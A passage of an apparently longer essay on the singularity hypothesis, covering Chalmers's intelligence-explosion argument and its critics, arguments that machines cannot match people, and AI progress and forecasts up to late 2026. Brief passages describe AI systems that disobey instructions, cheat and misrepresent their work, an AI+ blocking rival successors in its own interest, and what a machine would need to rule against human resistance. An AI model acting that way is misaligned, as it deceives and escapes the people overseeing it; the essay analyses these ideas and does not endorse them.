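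In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Even if returns were high in the 1940s, they could fall later, as Thorstad argues they do in most fields of research. He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they could not have done what he did.

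Chalmers could drop the word "intelligence" and talk only about design ability. Thorstad replies that the example still fails, because the machines that Turing designed had no obvious ability to design anything. It is also unclear whether Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person. His achievements look like good evidence that he was enormously better, in which case it is unsurprising that the difference between their designs was also large.

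These criticisms seem decisive against the example. They don't show that the thesis is false, and Chalmers never presented it as proven. Thorstad's evidence that it is false comes mostly from other areas of research, though he adds in a footnote that "scaling laws" fall short of the proportionality Chalmers requires. These laws describe how the errors of AI models decline as developers use larger models, more data and more processing. Chalmers's thesis is instead about how much a better designer improves the design, and a clever designer might find a way to use the same resources more efficiently.

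McDermott made a similar complaint, arguing that if each increase in intelligence is much smaller than the last, the series approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because each machine must exceed its maker by at least δ. This is correct, but if the gains shrink, at some point no machine can make a successor that meets the definition, and the series ends. Chalmers concedes that one may question this step and that his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it, though by Awret's account one of them, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, did suggest that greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design capacity.

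At a talk Chalmers gave in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience tested the reasoning by imagining a "superteacher", trained to surpass every existing teacher. Teachers can train other teachers, so a superteacher could train even better ones, who could train better ones still, and there would be a teaching explosion. Chalmers suggests that nobody may know how to train a superteacher, that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better, and that the capacity of the pupils' brains sets a limit. AI designers do not have to work with a fixed brain, so the comparison is not exact. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, and hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion. Whether Good's argument works must therefore depend on facts about AI design.

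Chalmers also argues that even if the thesis fails and machines never become much better thinkers than AI+, they could still become faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He says this being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. It would have to work about 160 million times as fast as the project did. However, much of the project's time went on building plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would not have shortened physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set. The argument works better for mathematics or programming than for anything that depends on slow experiments or construction.

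AI++ could also arrive slowly. The amplification argument covers only the designers' intelligence, but later generations could also have more designers and better equipment, which might make up for shrinking returns. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. A hundredfold increase would take about 230 years. That is much too slow for "soon after", but superintelligence arriving in the 23rd century would still fit the looser period in Chalmers's conclusion.

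The economist Robin Hanson thought that something like this would happen anyway. According to Awret, Hanson relied on long-run historical and economic growth and thought the relevant measure was what people and machines can do collectively. Chalmers quotes Hanson's point that IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, but replies that this adds up to only about 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but not AI++. He also sees little reason to expect economic and cultural growth to make up the difference within centuries.

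The case that AI will arrive within centuries is strong, and the step from AI to AI+ is short. The case for AI++ is weaker because it depends on a claim about design ability, which neither Chalmers nor his critics have measured.

### Intelligence as many abilities

Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single thing that could explode. According to *The Singularity, Again*, a blog post about a discussion of Chalmers's argument, Ned Block suggested human intelligence might be a "bag of tricks". Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people invent will be centred on human abilities. This did not trouble Chalmers, since such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

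Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires one ability, G, that amplifies itself, and another ability, H, that people care about and that rises with G. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning.

Let a system's G′ be the most G that it could build into another system. Chalmers calls G self-amplifying, relative to people, if people can build a system with more G than they have, and if from there on every increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′. Suppose people can build a system with δ times as much G as they have, where δ is greater than 1. That system has at least δ times their G′, so it can build another with at least δ times its own G. After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times the human level, and δⁿ grows without limit as n increases.

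The link between G and H can be much looser. For any level of H, there only has to be some level of G high enough to produce it. If a hundredfold rise in H required a thousandfold rise in G, machines gaining 10 percent in G per generation would need 73 generations to achieve that rise in H, compared with 49 for a hundredfold rise in G.

This is a good reply to Block, because an explosion can start from a single trick if that trick is building better systems. The reply still needs proportionality, which is now part of the definition of a self-amplifying ability. It also raises what Chalmers calls correlation obstacles, since programming ability might explode while the abilities to solve social problems, fight wars or make peace barely change.

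Chalmers suspects that enough abilities would rise together to make the explosion interesting, partly because a designer can build machines with abilities it lacks. He gives the example that being brilliant probably doesn't make an engineer happy, but a brilliant enough engineer might be able to create happy machines. He calls the strength of the correlations between abilities an open question and offers no measurements.

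### What could stop the explosion

Even if people and machines had the capacities that the argument requires, they might not use them. Chalmers calls such failures manifestation obstacles and includes defeaters among them. He divides defeaters into situational ones, such as disasters and resource shortages, and motivational ones, where the designers lack the will to continue or someone prevents them.

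Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. People may lose their enthusiasm as the event approaches, or governments may forbid the research. AI+ may also decline to build its successors, either because people designed it that way or because it is intelligent enough to see that a more capable successor would not be in its interests. It might also stop everyone else from building one. Chalmers is less worried about shortages. Most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or another resource, but he expects foreseeable supplies to last for many generations of AI+ and thinks AI+ would probably find new ones.

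A ban would be hard to maintain. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would probably not try to prevent AI+, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to get there first. A single AI+ that greatly valued building more intelligent successors might also be enough to set off the explosion. Chalmers thinks this may well be true if that machine were the first AI+, but if others already existed, they might be able to keep it under control.

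The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested a stranger defeater, based on Bostrom's argument that people may be living in a computer simulation. If intelligence explosions are likely, Prinz reasoned, then superintelligent beings have probably already created many simulated people, and present-day humans are probably among them. The creators would destroy their simulation before its inhabitants could become a threat. Chalmers replied that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once and look only at the final statistics, as scientists often do now, so hardly anyone would be watching. Prinz also thought that people might destroy themselves first, through weapons or environmental damage for example. Chalmers agreed that this was possible, but said he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that an intelligence explosion will happen unless a defeater prevents it.

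This reply shows that Chalmers's conclusion commits him to little. A critic can accept every premise and still expect no superintelligence, because she thinks people will ban it or machines will refuse to build it. If a shortage of chips or electricity stalled AI research, Chalmers could count that as a defeater too. He admits that the line between being prevented from using a capacity and never having it is blurry. To conclude that superintelligence will come, one has to add that no defeater will occur. Chalmers says only that it is "far from obvious" that there will be any.

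### Existing and ruling

Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will exist, absent defeaters. Someone could accept this even without that qualification and still expect people to keep the leading role.

The superintelligence might not be separate from people. Chalmers stipulates that a person whose thinking depends partly on implants or other non-biological technology counts as artificial if the technology is part of her cognitive system. If she is also intelligent enough, she is an AI+. His conclusion would therefore be true if enhanced people and their descendants became superintelligent, which would be much like the future Kurzweil hopes for.

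Chalmers's argument also doesn't show that a superintelligent machine would be in command. In the version with G and H, the power to take over the world is another ability that may or may not rise with the ability to design machines. When Chalmers discusses the values that designers might give AI, he does say that what happens in a world with AI++ may be "largely determined" by what an AI++ values. This is close to the claim that greater intelligence brings greater power, but none of his three premises supports that claim, and he doesn't argue for it separately.

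## Could it be impossible for machines to surpass people?

Chalmers's argument begins with the claim that people will eventually build machines at least as intelligent as humans. A few philosophers and scientists think this will always be impossible. If they are right, the crossover argument fails at its first step.

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make the most ambitious case of this kind. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. The book first came out in 2022, and its core argument is the same in the second edition. They hold that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is impossible for mathematical reasons. The argument runs:

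1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form that a computer can run.
3. To match human intelligence, a machine would have to run such a model.
4. Therefore no machine can match human intelligence, let alone surpass it.

Short summaries of the book often give only the first two premises, but the conclusion does not follow without the third. The anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) puts the third premise first when summarizing the argument.

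### What makes a system complex

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. A nuclear reactor in normal operation is a logic system in their sense, but it becomes a complex one if it runs out of control.

A hurricane is a complex system. It draws energy from the warm sea, so it does not settle into equilibrium. Air and water keep entering and leaving it, so it has no fixed boundary. A tiny difference in today's winds can grow into a large difference in its path next week. In a review of the book's first edition, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists four more features that Landgrebe and Smith attribute to complex systems. The parts and their interactions change over time, different kinds of parts play different roles, several physical forces act at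 once, and the system is "non-ergodic".

In a non-ergodic process, what happens to one individual over time can differ from the average over many individuals. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is equally likely to rise by 50 percent or fall by 40 percent in each round. Averaged over all possible outcomes, wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5 percent a round. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is more than $13,000, yet a gambler who wins half her rounds has about 52 cents left.

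They think the same problem undermines machine learning. Developers train a model by reducing its average error on past examples. Learning theory guarantees good results on new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution, roughly the same mix of situations. In human life the mix keeps changing, so low error in training does not ensure success later.

This limits what developers can guarantee, but a model may perform well without a guarantee, and people's performance isn't guaranteed either. Computers can also handle some non-ergodic processes. A short program can calculate both averages for the gamble and decline to play. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems, so their argument depends on systems for which nobody has good equations.

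### Could anyone model a brain?

One reply to those who think machines cannot surpass people draws on a 1985 proposal by the physicist David Deutsch that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Another reply relies on a theorem about neural networks. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, there is a network with a single hidden layer that approximates it as closely as one likes. If intelligent behaviour is such a function from inputs to outputs, some network can approximate it.

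Landgrebe and Smith argue that no one can find the brain's equations and measure the starting conditions, which would mean describing about 10²⁶ interacting particles along with their surroundings. They do not claim that the mind is non-physical, or that a computer could not run the equations if someone supplied them. The theorem about networks has a similar gap, because it proves that a suitable network exists but not that training would find it. It also assumes a fixed function.

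These answers are good, but they make "impossible" a weaker claim than it sounds. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, not a logical one. Smith said in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. He and Landgrebe now say they do not think the human mind can create the mathematics required, even with the help of algorithms. They may be right, but this is a prediction about what mathematicians can achieve, and they have not proved it.

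Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, points out that approximations are often good enough. There is no general formula for the paths of three bodies that attract one another, yet NASA landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought samples home. He accepts that weather and stock markets are much harder to approximate. It is also unclear how much of the brain a model would have to include. Computer circuits leak and misfire, but these faults contribute nothing to what the computer does, and much of the fine detail in neurons may be similar noise.

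### Does a machine have to model a brain at all?

The third premise seems to me the weakest.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that a machine can emulate the mind only partially, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. Their argument treats failing to predict a system as failing to match what it can do. Nobody can predict every move a chess grandmaster will make, but programs still beat grandmasters. To win, a program has to find good moves, which need not be the ones the grandmaster would have chosen.

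Simon makes the same point about hurricanes. A model may be unable to predict exactly where and when a particular storm will reach land but still generate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, engineers might never manage to copy a particular person exactly, as uploading someone to a computer would require, but a machine with human-level intelligence does not have to be a copy of anyone. In his longer paper, he compares such a machine to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that people used to make real music even though it could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing.

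A defender of the argument could say that intelligence means coping with complex surroundings, and that rough models are not good enough for this. Simon answers that if coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the weather and the stock market, then people do not cope. They pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella because they don't know what the weather will be. If coping means getting by with rules of thumb, computers can use them too.

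Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument from coping was flawed as Simon had set it out, but said it wasn't their argument. They also denied demanding a perfect copy of the brain. They objected that nobody can model even how a parrot masters a new situation while looking for food. In their view, engineers can build a device to meet a requirement only if they have a mathematical model that predicts how the device will behave.

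AI developers already build networks without a theory of how a person would produce the same outputs. They adjust billions of numbers in a network until its outputs improve, and then test it. Landgrebe and Smith call the result a huge "implicit" model and accept that such models can capture part of what people do. The remaining disagreement is about how large that part can become, and mathematics alone seems unlikely to settle it.

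### What machines were supposed to fail at

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, made a more specific prediction. They argued that no machine could master human dialogue, which they took to be necessary for general intelligence. A machine would have to discuss an open-ended variety of topics without the other person making special allowances for it. They saw three obstacles:

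- Dialogue does not meet the conditions for any known type of mathematical model.
- Conversations vary so much that no collection of them could be large enough for training.
- Speakers leave much of what they mean unsaid, so a machine cannot learn it from their words.

Language models now converse on almost any subject, which is hard to reconcile with this prediction. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the models merely compute likely continuations of a text and understand nothing. But in 2019 the pair set consciousness aside and asked only whether machines could interpret complex texts and hold a dialogue.

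In their 2026 essay, they also attack the tests that developers use to show progress. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, probably because the solutions were in their training data. Leading models scored about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks and includes some private code, when it was released. Similar models scored over 70 percent on the older test.

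Memorised solutions make a model look better than it is, but some of the flawed tests made models look worse by rejecting correct programs. Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad tests do not show that machines lack the ability in question. They predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed material that is not in their training data. New mathematics is one such challenge, and by late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that no person had proved before.

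Earlier predictions about what machines would never do have a poor record. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) gives two examples, that no machine would ever invent logical proofs and that none would beat a top professional at Go. Machines have since done both. These failures are a good reason to ask for an argument and not just a prediction. They do not refute Landgrebe and Smith, who give an argument for theirs.

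If Landgrebe and Smith's argument were sound, it would rule out the usual route to machine dominance, in which machines first surpass people in every area, but not machines that were better than people at a few things that bring power. Simon raises this possibility, and they reply that seeking power requires a will, which they think no machine can have. But a chess program wins without a will in their sense, and people could give a machine its goals. Butler's route to machine supremacy, in which people come to depend on machines, does not require general intelligence either.

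### Gödel's theorem and the limits of computation

Lucas (1961) tried to prove in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that minds are not machines. He used a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which derive statements from fixed axioms by fixed rules. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, so G is true.

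Lucas argued that every machine corresponds to a formal system, so for any given machine there is a truth that it cannot produce but that a person can see. Engineers could add that truth to the machine's axioms, but this would make a different machine with its own unprovable sentence.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* covers the main objections to the argument. A person can be sure that G is true only if she knows that the system is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they may be unable to establish their own consistency. Paul Benacerraf added that the system behind human thought might be too complicated for anyone to construct G for it. C. H. Whiteley proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Other people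 can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself, so people seem to have the same kind of limitation as machines.

Even if Lucas's argument is sound, machines could still overtake people. He allowed that a machine might do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and he called the question it could not answer niggling, even trivial. He wanted to show that minds and machines are different, not that minds are superior.

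The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and concluded that consciousness must arise from quantum processes. Chalmers's answer that engineers could exploit any such process too applies to Penrose, so his argument would at most rule out human-level intelligence on ordinary computers.

In the symposium on Chalmers's paper, Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence. Ordinary computers are "Turing-level" machines, while a "super-Turing" machine could compute things that no ordinary computer can, however long it ran. His reason was that Turing-level machines can never create super-Turing ones. He also held that people are super-Turing, which would put even human-level AI out of reach.

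Chalmers gave four replies:

- Intelligence varies enormously within one class. If people are Turing-level, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that Einstein is near the top.
- A Turing-level machine that could manipulate physical objects might assemble a super-Turing one.
- There is little reason to believe that people are super-Turing.
- If they are, engineers could exploit whatever natural process makes them so, as with Penrose's quantum processes.

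The first reply is enough to defeat the main argument. If the second argument is sound, it shows that people can compute something that ordinary computers cannot, but machines could still be better at everything else.

### Rules and understanding

Hubert Dreyfus argued in the 1970s that the brain does not work by applying explicit rules to symbols. A computer might store any number of facts about riding a bicycle, he thought, and still not know how to ride one. Chalmers replies that even if Dreyfus is right, the brain could be a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols, as artificial neural networks do. Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules has held up fairly well, since the leading AI systems now learn from examples instead. But because his argument applies to a method that developers have largely abandoned, it gives little reason to expect the newer one to fail.

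John Searle objected that running a program does not give a computer any understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back answers that a native speaker might have given, but he does not understand a word. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply. It would talk like a person, but Block thought it would have no intelligence at all.

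Chalmers's behavioural measure of intelligence avoids both objections, but he also thinks they fail. He argues that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain, as well as the same outputs, would have the important inner aspects of a mind. Whether or not he is right, Searle and Block both imagine a machine that already performs as well as a person, so neither gives any reason to expect it to fail at a task. Landgrebe and Smith recognised this difference in 2019, saying they went one step further than Searle by denying that a machine could even reproduce human conversation.

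## How far have machines surpassed people by the end of 2026?

Machines have overtaken people at some kinds of intellectual work but not at others, so there has been no single moment at which they became smarter than people. By December 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. But the best AI agent (a system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser) still failed at more than half of a set of freelance jobs that human professionals had completed.

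### Mathematics

The clearest case is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. A standard formula estimates how many prime numbers are below any number x, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. For example, there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by less than 20 billion.

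On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results by an AI model. One was a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in which the error in estimating the number of primes up to x may be as large as x raised to some fixed power between one half and one. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this version. The model found hidden connections between old concepts, whereas mathematicians had expected any proof to need new ones.

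Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof the next day. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

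Machines outdid all the mathematicians who had worked on the problem over 167 years, which is a far harder standard than any exam. However, Alpöge's proof came from a person and a machine working together. OpenAI's results are better evidence of what a machine can do alone, since the model mostly worked from a single prompt, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI*. He also reports that OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, so most of its attempts produced nothing the company announced. Few jobs tolerate so many failures, but they hardly matter in mathematics, because a computer can throw out the failed proofs and one correct proof settles a question for good.

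Mathematicians also do more than prove theorems, since they choose which questions to ask and explain the answers to each other. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the proof, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

### Software tasks

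METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of progress in software. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, give the same tasks to a model, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may finish much faster.

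The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that it had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new and harder tasks whose answers are easy to check, and estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

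The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. If the measured horizon is 27 hours, the true one might be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

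Equal multiples of task length do not represent equal gains in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes people. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily above that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI developers than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Recent progress looks more impressive as a result, because it took place above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily.

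Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures it examined, including METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This is much harder for a task such as choosing a research topic, where nobody may know for years whether an answer was good.

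### Unfamiliar puzzles and paid work

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, and Mowshowitz reports 79 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. People are still ahead on the standard setup, but models closed most of the gap in eight months.

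The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary work because it uses real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Evaluators compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and count how often a client would find it at least as good. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5.

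The professionals still did better on most projects. But they are specialists, and hardly anyone could do all the kinds of project in the index. An average person who had to attempt them alone would probably score well below 41 percent. So machines could have overtaken the average person at this kind of work while still trailing professionals.

### Where people still do better

Models do worse on real work than on most tests. Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. The six included the top two models on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Even in programming, one of the models' strongest subjects, a program that runs may not be good enough for a team to keep. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra 42.8 percent on FrontierCode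 2.0, which measures whether a change to an open-source program is good enough to accept (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

METR has also tested models on tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The gap is narrowing. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

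A model can be very useful and still show poor judgment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which experts used Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions. Some worked on viruses that infect bacteria and others on rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and overestimating how new a minor variation was. None of the reports on the viruses scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

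Reliability is a separate weakness. A time horizon describes tasks at which the model fails half the time, a failure rate few employers would accept from a person. METR models the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t as roughly 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ), where h is the horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is 27 hours and, for simplicity, that β is 1. The model would then succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. People also fail, and ErnestScribbler found that taking account of failed human attempts would raise the models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

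The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work is enormous. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. For the best models in September 2026, his extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate works out at about 12 minutes.

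These ratios are uncertain. Naam estimated the METR horizons from scores on a different index, and he had little comparable data from Anthropic. He also acknowledges the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Such tasks would count against a model in OpenAI's data, whereas METR's tasks are mostly ones that people have finished. But the direction of the gap is hard to dispute. OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) adds that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and misrepresent their work.

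People have a larger advantage in physical work, which none of these tests covers. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 made substantial progress on robotics evaluations and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. But people still do nearly all the work of repairing roofs and nursing patients, which is very different from designing a device. Chan and colleagues give the example of vaccines, which AI could help design faster but someone would still have to manufacture, distribute and give to each person.

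### What "smarter than humans" leaves out

With such an uneven record, whether machines are smarter than humans depends on what the comparison includes:

- **Which people?** Fable 5.2 may do better than an average person on a freelance project and worse than the professional who was paid for it.
- **Which abilities?** A model that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis may be a poor judge of which experiment to run.
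- **How reliably?** One success in ten is excellent for a mathematician attacking famous problems and disastrous for an airline pilot.
- **With what help?** A person using Claude can do things that neither could do alone.

Averaging the scores would not remove the ambiguity. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale of AI ability has equal units like those on a thermometer. Test scores can indicate that one model is better than another, but not how much better. For example, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in a year, but this doesn't mean that agents became sixteen times as capable. The projects that agents still fail might need only a little more skill, or a kind of skill that no agent has yet.

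Chalmers's argument had the same difficulty in comparing gains in intelligence. The difficulty is less serious for the claim that machines can overtake people, because that claim requires only ranking the two, not measuring the gap between them.

Some abilities matter much more than others in determining who rules. Proving theorems, for example, does not by itself give anyone a say over what happens to a forest. To have the final say over large-scale events, a machine would probably need to carry out long plans while people tried to stop it, judge what those people would do, win allies and get physical work done. Skill at hacking or AI research could also matter a great deal. People still lead in long projects, judgment and physical work, and success in these areas is hard to measure. The tests with the most dramatic results are therefore weak evidence about who would rule.

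People's remaining advantages may offer less protection than they seem to. A machine that could earn money could pay people to do its physical work, and an unreliable one could make many attempts if its failures did little harm. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond; a government would waste that time if it waited for machines to surpass people at everything.

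### How the forecasts have fared

Chalmers's 2010 paper collected several forecasts that gave dates, including those of Good and Kurzweil. It also cited the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who in 1996 expected the singularity by 2021.

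| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Four years left |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | The singularity by 2021 | Did not happen |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A machine passes the Turing test by 2029 | Three years left |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040 | Depends on the definition |

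Good's and Yudkowsky's predictions were clearly too early, and Chalmers may have been too cautious. His standard for human-level AI is the average person, whom the leading models already far exceed at mathematics and programming. But an average person can also learn a new job over several months and do it dependably, and there is little evidence that any model can. If the standard includes that ability, human-level AI has not arrived, though it would no longer be surprising if it arrived well before 2040.

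Some recent shorter-term forecasts have erred in the other direction. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be under about 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Her doubts in March were reasonable, because the new model's true horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

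In surveys, researchers have mostly given dates later than 2026. In one that Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013, the median expert gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2040. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and their combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. All these surveys came before the results of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers expect now.

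The 2023 survey still shows how much wording matters. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task and when they would be able to take over every occupation. The date for even odds was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two events should happen at about the same time. Because the answers to nearly the same question differed by 69 years, no single date from such a survey deserves much confidence.

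## How does Bostrom derive a fast rise to superintelligence?

In the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how long a machine at human level would take to become radically superintelligent. He thinks it would probably take years at most and might take only days. When machines will reach human level is a separate question, so someone could expect that to take another century and still expect the step from there to superintelligence to take a week.

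Unlike Kurzweil, Bostrom puts little weight on historical trends. He admits that nothing in history resembles such a rapid change, since the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions took decades to millennia. His case therefore depends on his reasons for thinking AI would be different.

### Takeoff speeds and the crossover

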